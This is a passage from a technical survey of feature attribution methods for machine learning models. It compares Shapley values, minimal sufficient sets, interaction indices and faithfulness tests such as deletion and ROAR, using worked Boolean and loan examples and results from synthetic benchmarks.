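DeepLift compares a network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a baseline input, and B-ReX is the team's own method. The gradient does surprisingly well on the hardest function, given that slopes make little sense for binary columns. KernelSHAP's scores are strikingly low for a method that estimates the Shapley values three rows above it. The team ran it with the software's default settings, so it probably scored low because it sampled too few of the 4,096 feature subsets.

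Some of the errors in such a table may be mistakes in the answer key. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues object to its treatment of "true OR true", where neither input is decisive but both seem important. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, also think the benchmark mishandles redundant inputs, but for nearly the opposite reason. They say its key approximates the largest set of informative inputs, when one true input would be enough. Anyone using the datasets should check the listed answer for these rows before counting a method as wrong.

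Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues instead propose a graded answer, the degree of responsibility, which comes from the philosophical theory of causation. A feature's responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other features that must change before the feature becomes decisive, meaning that changing it alone flips the output. For the input (1, 1), each feature has a responsibility of 1 under AND and XOR, because it is already decisive. Under OR, each has a responsibility of ½, because the other feature must change to 0 first.

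They compared several methods with this key on random formulas of 3 to 10 variables, using a distance that is 0 for a perfect match. On the ten-variable formulas that could include XOR and NOT, the average distance was 0.07 for B-ReX, 0.11 for integrated gradients and 0.27 for Shapley values. With only AND and OR, the averages were 0.05, 0.08 and 0.18. However, they designed B-ReX to estimate responsibility, and Shapley values measure something else. The results are good evidence that B-ReX estimates responsibility accurately, but they don't show whether responsibility is the right thing to measure.

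Schwenke and Atzmueller set a more lenient test, in which a method only has to rank the inputs that the prediction needs above inputs that never affect the label. Their datasets combine AND, OR and XOR gates with a block of irrelevant inputs. They applied 12 attribution methods to convolutional networks and transformers, focusing on the 233 models with perfect accuracy on held-out rows. Every method sometimes ranked a needed input below an irrelevant one. This is more worrying than a low score against a strict answer key, because the result mostly doesn't depend on how a method divides credit. However, a method that correctly gives both XOR inputs a score of zero, as in the first table above, would fail if an irrelevant input received a slightly positive score.

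### Features that suffice for the prediction

A different kind of answer key lists the features that are enough to produce the prediction. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) defines a minimal sufficient subset as a set of features that is enough for the model to make the same or nearly the same prediction, and that contains no smaller set that is also enough. For the input (1, 1), the AND model has one such set, $\{x_1, x_2\}$, and the OR model has two, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$. The applicant in the first example could then see that the guarantor is necessary under AND but not under OR.

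For XOR, which features are sufficient for a prediction depends on what happens to the other features. If absent features become 0, the empty set is sufficient for the input (1, 1), because XOR outputs 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Researchers who work with formal logic use a stricter definition, under which a set is sufficient only if it guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, so XOR needs both features.

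Camburu and colleagues use a toy model of film reviews to show how far sufficient sets and Shapley values can diverge. The model returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7. The minimal sufficient set contains only "nice", but the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because the model would return 0.6 for "good" if "nice" were absent.

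The gap is wider for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. The sufficient set is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so "nice", which is not in the sufficient set, gets about three times the credit of "very", which is. Both answers describe the model correctly. The sufficient set identifies the rule that fired, while the Shapley values average over the model's outputs when parts of the sentence are missing.

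Neither minimal sufficient sets nor Shapley values are the better answer key in every case. Another of their models adds up the opinions in a beer review, and for "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" the smell and the taste cancel out. The only minimal sufficient set is "amazing" and "appearance", which leaves out the opinions on smell and taste even though the model used them. Shapley values give credit to all of the words involved, but they give "taste" 0.03 and "smell" 0.15, although the model weighs the two equally.

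Removing words can also create effects that are absent from the full text. In the same study, one model rates only the smell of a beer and links each opinion word to the nearest aspect word, such as "tastes" or "smell". For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the word "peculiar" decides the score, and the sufficient set contains just "peculiar" and "smell". The Shapley calculation also runs the model on versions without "Tastes", where the model links "horrible" to "smell" instead. As a result, "horrible" gets about the same score as "peculiar", and "Tastes" gets about twice that in absolute value. Sufficient sets have the same problem with "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing" in a model that rates taste. When "smell" and the first "amazing" are removed, the model links the second "amazing" to "Tastes", so the second appears in a minimal sufficient set although it describes the smell.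 Shapley values handle this example better, giving 0.42 to the first "amazing" and 0.08 to the second.

Camburu and colleagues conclude that a prediction can have at least two correct attributions, and that researchers should state which one a method is meant to find. They point out that earlier researchers had compared the two kinds of method on synthetic data without mentioning the difference. These data included the XOR and switch datasets that Jianbo Chen and co-authors published in 2018. The two correct attributions are the same on those datasets, so it is easy to assume that a prediction has only one.

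### The logical objection to Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that Shapley values are the wrong answer. They use the strict definition of sufficiency and call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) observes that if we write each minimal sufficient set as an if-then rule, no rule includes an irrelevant feature.

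Their main example is a function of four binary features that outputs 1 only when $x_1$ is 0 and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is 1. It could describe a lender that sends an application for manual review if the applicant is new ($x_1 = 0$) and exactly one of three checks raises a warning. An application with no warnings never goes to review, whether or not the applicant is new. For a new applicant with no warnings, the three checks are therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and being new is irrelevant.

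When a fair coin flip sets each absent feature, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.172, and each of the three checks gets −0.120. The irrelevant feature, $x_1$, therefore has the largest score in absolute size. Its score comes from hypothetical applicants. Three of the 16 possible applications go to review, and this share rises to 3 of 8 once we know that the applicant is new. Adding $x_1$ raises the expected output in every ordering except those in which all three checks come before it.

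To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.7% of them, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one. Each function has 16 inputs and one such input is enough to count it, so the problem is less common across individual inputs. It occurred in 105,184 of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature had the largest absolute score outright in fewer than 0.2% of combinations. Trained models are likely to be more regular than a typical function in this set, so the rates in practice could be quite different.

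In the example, $x_1$ pushes towards review and the three checks push away from it, so a careful reader might not confuse them. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that $x_1$ still shouldn't have a score in either direction, because it can neither produce this prediction nor change it. They also found that in 11.7% of the functions an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one with the same sign.

A stronger defence is that Shapley values measure something different. They divide the difference between this prediction and the average one among the features, and being new does raise an applicant's expected output when the results of the checks are unknown. The Dummy rule from the previous section gives zero to a feature that never affects the output, so it doesn't apply to $x_1$, which affects the output for other applicants. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an earlier claim by the Shapley advocates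 Strumbelj and Kononenko that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. This holds if the feature has no influence on the model's output for any input, but it can fail if the feature only lacks influence on this particular prediction. Quoting the claim is a fair criticism of how people have promoted Shapley values, but it doesn't show an error in the definition.

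*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends its notion of relevance against doubts by noting that researchers have used it since the 1990s in logic-based abduction, the formal study of reasoning from an observation to its explanation. But this history doesn't make it the right notion for everyone who uses attributions.

Defenders of Shapley values can also appeal to intuition. Lundberg and Lee told people a story about three colleagues whose joint pay depended on the highest score among them. The colleagues scored 5, 4 and 0, and participants divided the money 3, 2 and 0, exactly as the Shapley formula does. Under the sufficiency rule, only the first colleague would count. Camburu and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee don't report how many people took part or what guidelines participants received. The study also asked about sharing money fairly, and what people consider a fair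 split may not describe well how a model works.

Relevance also has weaknesses as a ground truth. It is binary, so a feature that matters in one combination out of thousands counts as much as one that matters in half of them. That one combination may even be impossible, like the very light two-metre adult in the previous section. Marques-Silva and Huang also acknowledge that the logical calculations can take a lot of computation. But they are right that ranking features by absolute Shapley value is a poor way to tell which ones a particular prediction depended on. Sufficient sets are the better ground truth for someone who wants to know whether changing a feature could have altered the decision.

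### Scores for pairs of features

So far, every dispute has been about how to squeeze a joint effect into individual scores. Benchmarks such as *XAI-Units* evaluate attributions in that form. An interaction index instead gives the joint effect a score of its own. For two features it is

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

where $v(S)$ is again the output when only the features in $S$ are present. This is the effect of adding $x_1$ when $x_2$ is present, minus its effect when $x_2$ is absent, so it is zero if the two don't interact. For the input (1, 1), the results are:

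| Model | Each feature alone, zeros | Pair, zeros | Each feature alone, fair coins | Pair, fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| OR | +1 | −1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| XOR | +1 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |

The pair score is positive when the features add more together than separately, and negative when they add less. Each feature's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half the pair score, which is why AND (0 + ½) and OR (1 − ½) looked the same. The pair score also distinguishes OR from the additive model with the same Shapley values, because the additive model's pair score is zero.

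With more than two features, the Shapley interaction index averages this difference over all subsets of the other features:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

Twelve features have 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, so an explanation that covers every group soon becomes longer than most people will read. Researchers usually set a maximum group size, but they disagree about how to share out the effects of larger groups and have proposed several competing indices.

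*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) tested some of these methods on functions with known interactions. The functions had eight features and included $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3x_4$, an XOR, a product of three features and a rule that switched between two formulas. Each method scored every pair of features, and Oh measured how many of the highest-scoring pairs were real interactions. When the true function served as the model, k-SII, a version of the index above, identified every interacting pair. On random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on noisy samples, 94% to 95% of its top pairs were correct. TreeSHAP's interaction scores reached 91% on the tree models.

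The drop on trained models may not be due to errors in the methods. As Oh points out, a trained model can contain interactions that the original function lacks, so an index that correctly reports one is marked wrong when judged against the data. This does not explain the results for Friedman's H-statistic, an older global measure. Only 15% of its top pairs were correct for the neural network, while the other indices, averaged over the same predictions, ranked the true pairs first every time. The H-statistic measures what fraction of a pair's effect is due to interaction. When two features have almost no effect, a little noise can make up a large fraction of it, which may explain the incorrect pairs.

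Even a correct pair score can be ambiguous. With fair coins, Oh calculates a score of −0.25 for both OR at (1, 1) and AND at (1, 0). In the OR case, $x_1$ is redundant because $x_2$ is enough by itself, while in the AND case, $x_1$ is useless because $x_2$ is missing. An applicant would want to know which case applies, because the first has a feature to spare and the second needs another one. Reporting the individual effects alongside the pair score resolves the ambiguity, since $x_2$ alone raises the expected output by 0.25 in the OR case and lowers it by 0.25 in the AND case.

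Oh's method labels each feature as redundant, gated (switched off by another feature) or one of four other types. On trained models, it recognized 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones. A rule that used only the first feature's own effect and the pair score inevitably recognized none of either, because those two numbers are the same in both cases. When Oh also supplied the sign of the partner's effect, the rule based on k-SII recognized 99% of redundant cases and 75% of gated ones. Existing indices therefore provided the necessary information, but only if the user knew which feature was the partner.

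Real data have more complicated patterns than these formulas, but nobody knows their true interactions. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) combines real data with known interactions in a benchmark for audits that compare a language model's answers across personas with different attributes. It uses real answers from three models to build datasets that keep the effects of single attributes but contain no interactions. It then shifts the answers for every persona with a chosen combination of attributes by a known amount. A detection method should flag only those combinations, so the benchmark can count both missed interactions and false alarms. One of its four scenarios copies a pattern between gender identity and sexual orientation from the real answers.

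Methods for larger models still often lack a test of this kind. *ProxySPEX* (2025), an interaction method for language models, also looks for interactions among the training images of an image classifier. It found near-duplicate images whose influence overlapped, and images of different classes that jointly influenced a prediction. These findings are plausible, but there was no list of known interactions to check them against. Schnake, Rezaei Jafaria and colleagues (2025) assign relevance to logical relationships between features rather than to individual features. For an OR, such an explanation could attribute the loan to "guarantor or savings" as a whole, without dividing the attribution between the two.

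## Scoring an attribution against the known answer

Researchers use several metrics to measure how far an attribution is from the known answer, and the choice of metric can change which method ranks best. In the formulas below, $e_j$ is the method's score for feature $j$, $g_j$ is the correct score, $d$ is the number of features, and $R$ is the set of relevant features.

### Scores for a set of relevant features

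**Precision at k** is the share of the method's $k$ highest-scoring features, $T_k$, that are relevant:

$$P@k = \frac{|T_k \cap R|}{k}$$

If $k$ is larger than the number of relevant features, $|R|$, even a perfect ranking scores below 1, so $k$ is often set to $|R|$. Recall divides the same overlap by $|R|$ instead of $k$. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses both precision and recall for methods that select features without scoring them, since a method could get perfect recall by selecting every feature.

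**Mean rank** measures how deep a reader must go into the ranking to find every relevant token, averaged over the $N$ texts in a benchmark:

$$\mathrm{MR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{j \in R_n} \mathrm{rank}_n(j)$$

Suppose two tokens decide a label. One method ranks them 1st and 3rd, and another ranks them 1st and 40th. Both methods have a precision at 2 of one half, but their depths, the ranks of the worst-placed relevant token, are 3 and 40. Because depth depends only on that token, a few bad texts can dominate the average.

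The **share of attribution** on the relevant features, which Zhou and colleagues use for methods that score every feature, is

$$\mathrm{Attr}\%(R) = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} |e_j|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |e_j|}$$

The remaining share of the attribution falls on noise features. Unlike precision, this measure penalises small scores on those features even when they all rank below the relevant ones.

### Scores for rankings and amounts

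**Pearson correlation** measures how closely the method's scores follow the correct ones along a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)(g_j - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 \, \sum_j (g_j - \bar g)^2}}$$

**Spearman correlation** applies the same formula to the features' ranks, with tied features sharing their average rank. The size of the gaps between scores therefore doesn't affect it.

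Two further scores treat each attribution as a distribution, with no negative scores and a total of 1. **Similarity** is the sum of the minima, and **Kullback–Leibler divergence** measures how badly the method's distribution stands in for the correct one:

$$\mathrm{SIM} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \min(e_j, g_j), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j \log\frac{g_j}{e_j}$$

Identical attributions have a similarity of 1 and a divergence of 0. A feature with a correct score of zero adds nothing to either sum.

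Suppose the correct attribution for five features is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0). Method A gives (0.35, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10) and method B gives (0.10, 0.20, 0.70, 0, 0).

| Score | Perfect value | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Depth needed to find all relevant features | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Share on relevant features | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Share on noise features | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
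| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.96 | −0.03 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Similarity | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

Methods A and B tie on precision, B does better on noise share, and A does better on the last four scores. Method B would suit a developer who wants to know which columns to drop, because it gives no credit to the irrelevant ones. But it gives 70% of the credit to the least important relevant feature, so it would be a poor way to tell an applicant the main reason for a decision.

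Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite when an attribution gives zero to a relevant feature. Suppose a method C gives (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0, 0). Its similarity is 0.90, which is better than A's, but its divergence is infinite. To avoid this, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* adds a small constant to $e_j$. If the constant is 0.001, C's divergence is about 0.36, between A's and B's. If it is $10^{-10}$, the divergence is about 1.98 and C ranks last.

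Similarity is sensitive to small scores on many irrelevant features. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) compared 13 methods on images with known answers, using similarity and a distance that measures how far importance would have to move across the image to match the known answer. On their first dataset, guided backpropagation ranked first by distance but seventh by similarity, because it scattered small scores over the background. Adebayo and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation's output did not change when they randomized a model's weights, so a method can match a known answer drawn from the data while telling us little about the model.

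Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, found reversals on tables similar to those in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Katakam trained neural networks on three synthetic datasets with 20 columns each and compared five methods, including a new one called AGOP-IxG, which filters out gradient directions that are rarely important in the training data. On the linear dataset, LIME had the best precision (0.915, against 0.895 for AGOP-IxG) but put 17% of its attribution on noise columns, compared with 7% for AGOP-IxG. On a nonlinear dataset, the precision of SHAP and AGOP-IxG differed by no more than 0.001, but SHAP put 41% of its attribution on noise columns and AGOP-IxG put 24% there.

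Some of the scores in this comparison are low partly because of ties in the correct answer. Fifteen columns of the linear dataset have a correct score of exactly zero, but a real method almost never gives two columns exactly the same score. Even a method that ranks the five relevant columns perfectly and puts the other 15 below them can therefore reach a Spearman correlation of only about 0.76. AGOP-IxG's score of 0.71 is close to this maximum.

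No method had a precision above 0.52 on the nonlinear dataset, perhaps for a related reason. The formula for each class uses only two or three of the five informative columns, so the correct "top five" for a row probably includes columns with a true score of zero.

The noise shares may also overstate attribution error. Katakam's networks fitted noisy training labels with 100% accuracy, so they probably made some use of the irrelevant columns. A faithful attribution would reflect that use, but the noise share would count it as an error.

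### What absolute values and normalizing discard

Before scoring, researchers often take the absolute value of each feature's score and divide it by the sum of the absolute values. In the loan example from the first section, this turns the attribution (+0.2, −0.3, −0.3) into (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). An attribution with every sign reversed gives the same result, even though the applicant would conclude from it that their short time in the job had helped.

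*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. SHAP's scores had a weak but significant correlation with the features' importance (0.26) and essentially none with the direction of their effects (−0.05). A benchmark that drops the signs would record only the first result.

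Dividing by the total discards the size of the effects. An attribution of (+0.002, −0.003, −0.003) also becomes (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), even though the prediction barely differs from the baseline. For such a prediction, tiny estimation errors can turn into large shares. If every score is zero, as with the Shapley values for XOR in the previous section, the shares are undefined.

### Deleting the most important features

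Most real datasets have no known correct attributions, so researchers use substitutes that require only the model. The most common is a deletion test. It replaces the highest-scoring features with a baseline, usually one after another, and records how far the model's output falls. A faster fall counts as evidence of a better attribution. Comprehensiveness, a common version for text, measures the drop after removing the top tokens, while sufficiency measures the drop when only those tokens remain.

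*TabSHAP* (2026) applies a deletion test to a language model that reads a table row as text. It deletes column names and their values from the prompt and tracks the probability of the class the model originally predicted. It compares its own deletion order with a random order and one from TreeSHAP.

Another substitute, infidelity, checks whether the scores predict the effect of a random change $I$ to the input:

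$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\Big(\sum_j e_j I_j - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

The result depends on the changes the researcher chooses. If they are tiny, the gradient will do well on any smooth model, almost by definition. Sarpong and Commey mention the simpler check of whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Methods with the completeness property pass it automatically, even if they divide the total badly among the features.

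Zhou and colleagues object that deletion fails on an OR. In the guarantor-or-savings model from the previous section, whichever feature the test deletes first looks useless. Deleting more features partly solves this, because the output falls once both are gone. It falls earliest if the ranking puts both at the top, so the correct pair still scores better over the full curve. But an attribution that credits only the guarantor, which is sufficient alone, can score badly because savings might come anywhere in the rest of its ranking. The problem is worse with XOR. With a baseline of zeros, deleting both inputs of (1, 1) restores the original output, so the correct pair gets a comprehensiveness of zero.

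Correlated features cause a similar problem on real data. *MCIR* (2026) notes that the remaining features may compensate for the deleted ones, and that a deletion curve can't show whether they did. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in these tests is also highly sensitive to the baseline.

Different substitutes can also prefer opposite explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for every pair among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A small loan model shows how it happens:

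$$f(x) = 0.6\,(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$$

Here $x_1$ is a guarantor, $x_2$ is savings and $x_3$ is a permanent contract, and the applicant has all three. Suppose one explanation names only the guarantor and another names only the contract.

| Explanation | Output with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
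| Guarantor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Contract | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The guarantor scores higher on sufficiency, and the contract scores higher on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which test to use, and that people should choose based on what the explanation is for. One of their examples is the notice of "principal reasons" that US lenders must send to applicants they reject. This is a sensible way to choose a test for a particular use, but it means that a method can't be called "the most faithful" without specifying the use.

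### Removing features and retraining

Deletion creates inputs unlike any in the training data, so a drop in accuracy may only show that the model performs badly on unfamiliar inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR replaces the highest-scoring features in both the training and the test data, trains a new model from scratch, and measures its accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels reduced the original classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained classifier reached 63.5%.

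They also tested ROAR on a synthetic table with a known answer. Each row has 16 columns,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

and the label says whether $z$ is positive. Only four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four columns contain the signal. When Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 first, the accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until they began to remove the four informative columns. They concluded that deletion without retraining rewards the worst possible ranking.

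This is correct about data truth but doubtful about model truth. The 12 columns are suppressor variables because they contain the interference $\eta$, which also affects the four informative columns. A least-squares model will generally use them, so removing them damages that model. Retraining hides the damage because the new model can find another way to cancel $\eta$.

Zhou and colleagues raise a related objection. Suppose a table lists income in both dollars and euros, and the model uses only the dollar column. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to dollars. If we remove that column and retrain, the new model uses euros and is just as accurate, so ROAR treats the attribution as wrong.

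Hooker and colleagues anticipated redundant features and recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, since a sudden fall would show that the last copy had been removed. This works if the attribution ranks both copies near the top. But a faithful attribution gives the euro column zero, so it ranks no higher than the irrelevant columns and the fall may come very late. Hooker and colleagues also recommend masking, before retraining, any inputs that the model is known to ignore. This would solve the problem for a linear model with a weight of zero on euros, but with a neural network, we use an attribution method to find out which inputs it ignores.

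*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised 2026) proves that an attribution can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. In a version of the paper's counterexample, the label is the result of the first of two fair coin flips. One model predicts the label from the first flip and another from the second, so the second model is right only half the time. A faithful attribution for the second model ranks the second flip highest. ROAR removes that flip, and the retrained model uses the first flip and is always right, so the attribution gets the worst possible score. An attribution that always ranks the first flip highest would get the best possible score for both models, even though it depends on neither.

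They found a similar effect on three image datasets. Blurring the attributions can't add information about a model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for a variant called ROAD. Blurring makes ROAR remove whole patches of an image, which destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. On bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels and 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same area. Columns in a table have no neighbours, so this bias toward patches doesn't carry over, but the coin example applies to tables directly.

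ROAR may also fail to separate methods. Katakam ran it on two real tables, Adult Income and Credit Card Default, removing up to half the columns. On Adult Income, accuracy averaged 79% to 80% across the range of removals for all five methods, compared with 81.5% for the original model. AGOP-IxG, which had the best Spearman correlation on all three synthetic datasets, came last by a small margin. Katakam attributes this to ROAR's use of a global ranking, which averages the local scores. Redundant columns would also produce such a result, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

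### Testing the substitutes against known answers

A substitute that works should give a high score to an attribution already known to be correct. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover tested this with decision trees in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024; journal version 2025). A decision tree makes its prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits, so anyone can read off which features it used. The researchers trained trees on two sets of 52,000 synthetic images, treating each pixel as a separate feature, and applied four substitutes to explanations built from the trees' own splits.

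| Substitute | Perfect value | Plain backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

The first two tests correlate the scores of deleted pixels with the change in output, and region perturbation is a deletion test. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four tests is reliable enough for real use. Blacked-out pixels look more unusual on textured backgrounds, and the results there are good evidence that unusual inputs distort these tests.

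The case against the tests is weaker than the table suggests, because the "perfect" explanation is partly a matter of choice. The splits show which pixels the tree used, but the importance assigned to each pixel comes from how well its splits sorted the training data. This need not match how much the output changes when the pixel changes, so a low score from a substitute test could be correct. Region perturbation also measures the size of a drop in output, which need not be 1 even for a perfect ranking.

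Diagnosticity does not require exact amounts. It is the share of cases in which a substitute metric scores a faithful explanation better than an unfaithful one, so guessing would achieve one half. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work by Chan and co-authors that used random explanations as the unfaithful ones. Random explanations are easy to tell from faithful ones, so a metric that does this may still be unable to choose between LIME and SHAP. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instead edits models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, and extends the approach to natural-language explanations.

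Recent work on large language models still relies on the substitutes. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) evaluates token attributions by replacing either the top tokens or all the other tokens with zero vectors. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the paper's own method had a combined score of 30.2, random attributions scored 1.5, and the plain gradient scored 0.1. We can't tell from this test whether the gradient finds the wrong tokens or the model reacts unpredictably to vectors that correspond to no word. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses attributions from a Llama model to train other classifiers, and evaluates explanations by comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

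*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) adds "soft" versions of both scores, which keep every token but randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero, with a probability that depends on the token's attribution score. This keeps the altered input closer to the model's training data, although a partly zeroed embedding still doesn't correspond to any word.

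## Tables generated from known functions

Most benchmarks that use invented tables follow the same steps:

1. Choose a distribution for the columns, such as incomes and years in a job that tend to rise together.
2. Choose a function that gives each row a label, such as "approve if twice the income plus the years in the job is more than 10".
3. Add columns that the function ignores, such as the last digit of the applicant's phone number.
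4. Train a model on the rows and their labels.
5. Compute the correct attribution for each test row.
6. Run the attribution methods on the model and score them against the correct attribution.

The fifth step can start from the chosen function, as in Katakam's benchmark, or from the trained model. Starting from the function gives data truth, in which income and years in the job matter and the phone number doesn't. Starting from the model gives model truth, but the researcher then has to choose a definition, such as the Shapley value, and may need the distribution from the first step to calculate it.

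### Importance as a share of the output

*Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis* (Cortez and Embrechts, 2011) uses two functions of three columns. Each column has 1,000 normally distributed values with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 125.

$$y = 0.7\sin\frac{\pi x_1}{2000} + 0.3\sin\frac{\pi x_2}{2000}$$

$$y = \sin\frac{\pi x_1}{2000}\left(1 + 0.15\sin\frac{\pi x_2}{250}\right)$$

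Cortez and Embrechts tested sensitivity analysis, which varies a model's inputs over a range of values and measures how much its output changes, on data generated from two functions. The first function adds the effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second multiplies them. In both, they put the impact of $x_1$ at about 70%, followed by $x_2$, while $x_3$ has no effect. They counted a result as correct if it ranked $x_1$ above $x_2$ and gave $x_3$ exactly zero.

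Varying one column at a time worked well only when the labels were numbers. When Cortez and Embrechts divided the labels into three classes, they had to vary all three columns together, and even this failed in four cases.

The 70% figure depends on how we measure a change in output. In the first function, the two sine terms cover the same range, so $x_1$ accounts for 70% of the total if we add up the ranges. If we add up the variances instead, its share is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. Cortez and Embrechts noticed this pattern in their results, where the variance measure gave more importance to the top input than the other two measures did.

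*Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining models* (Cortez and Embrechts, 2013) extended the tests to ten synthetic tasks and four types of model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* describes this approach as one of the first of its kind but criticizes it for giving global answers. In a row where $x_1$ is exactly average and $x_2$ is not, $x_2$ accounts for the whole difference from the average row's output, although $x_1$ is more important overall.

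### A relevant set for each row

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) built four datasets in which the correct answer for each row is a set of relevant features. In the first three, each row has ten values drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The probability of a positive label is proportional to $e^{g(x)}$, where $g$ is a known function of the row. If the negative label has a weight of 1, this probability is $1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$.

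| Dataset | $g(x)$ | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | $x_1x_2$ | 1 and 2 |
| Orange skin | $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2-4$ | 1 to 4 |
| Nonlinear additive | $-100\sin(2x_1)+2\lvert x_2\rvert+x_3+e^{-x_4}$ | 1 to 4 |
| Switch | The orange skin formula on features 2 to 5, or the nonlinear additive formula on features 6 to 9 | 1 and the four in use |

In the switch dataset, $x_1$ comes from one of two normal distributions, centred on 3 and −3, and the distribution it comes from determines which formula applies. The paper is inconsistent about which distribution goes with which formula, so anyone who reuses the dataset should check the code.

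Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset and compared six attribution methods, including their own, L2X. L2X trains a second network to pick the $k$ most informative features for each row. It did best on the nonlinear additive and switch datasets. DeepLift, SHAP and L2X did best on XOR, and every method was close to perfect on orange skin.

Chen and colleagues gave L2X an advantage by setting $k$ to the true number of relevant features, which a user with real data wouldn't know. Their score, the median rank of the relevant features, was also lenient. With four relevant features, the score is 2.5 whether a method ranks them 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th or 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 10th, so a method can rank a relevant feature last without getting a worse score.

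In the nonlinear additive dataset, the formula as printed makes the sine term larger than the other three terms combined in about 98% of rows. A network could therefore predict nearly every label from $x_1$ alone, and a faithful attribution for that network would fail a test that expects four relevant features.

Chen and colleagues considered it safe to assume, based on error rates, that the networks had learned the relevant features and ignored the noise. On the nonlinear additive dataset, a low error rate shows only that the network learned to use $x_1$. On XOR, even a perfect model would be right only about 63% of the time because the labels are noisy, so a high error rate doesn't show that the network failed to learn the function.

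### Correlated and redundant columns

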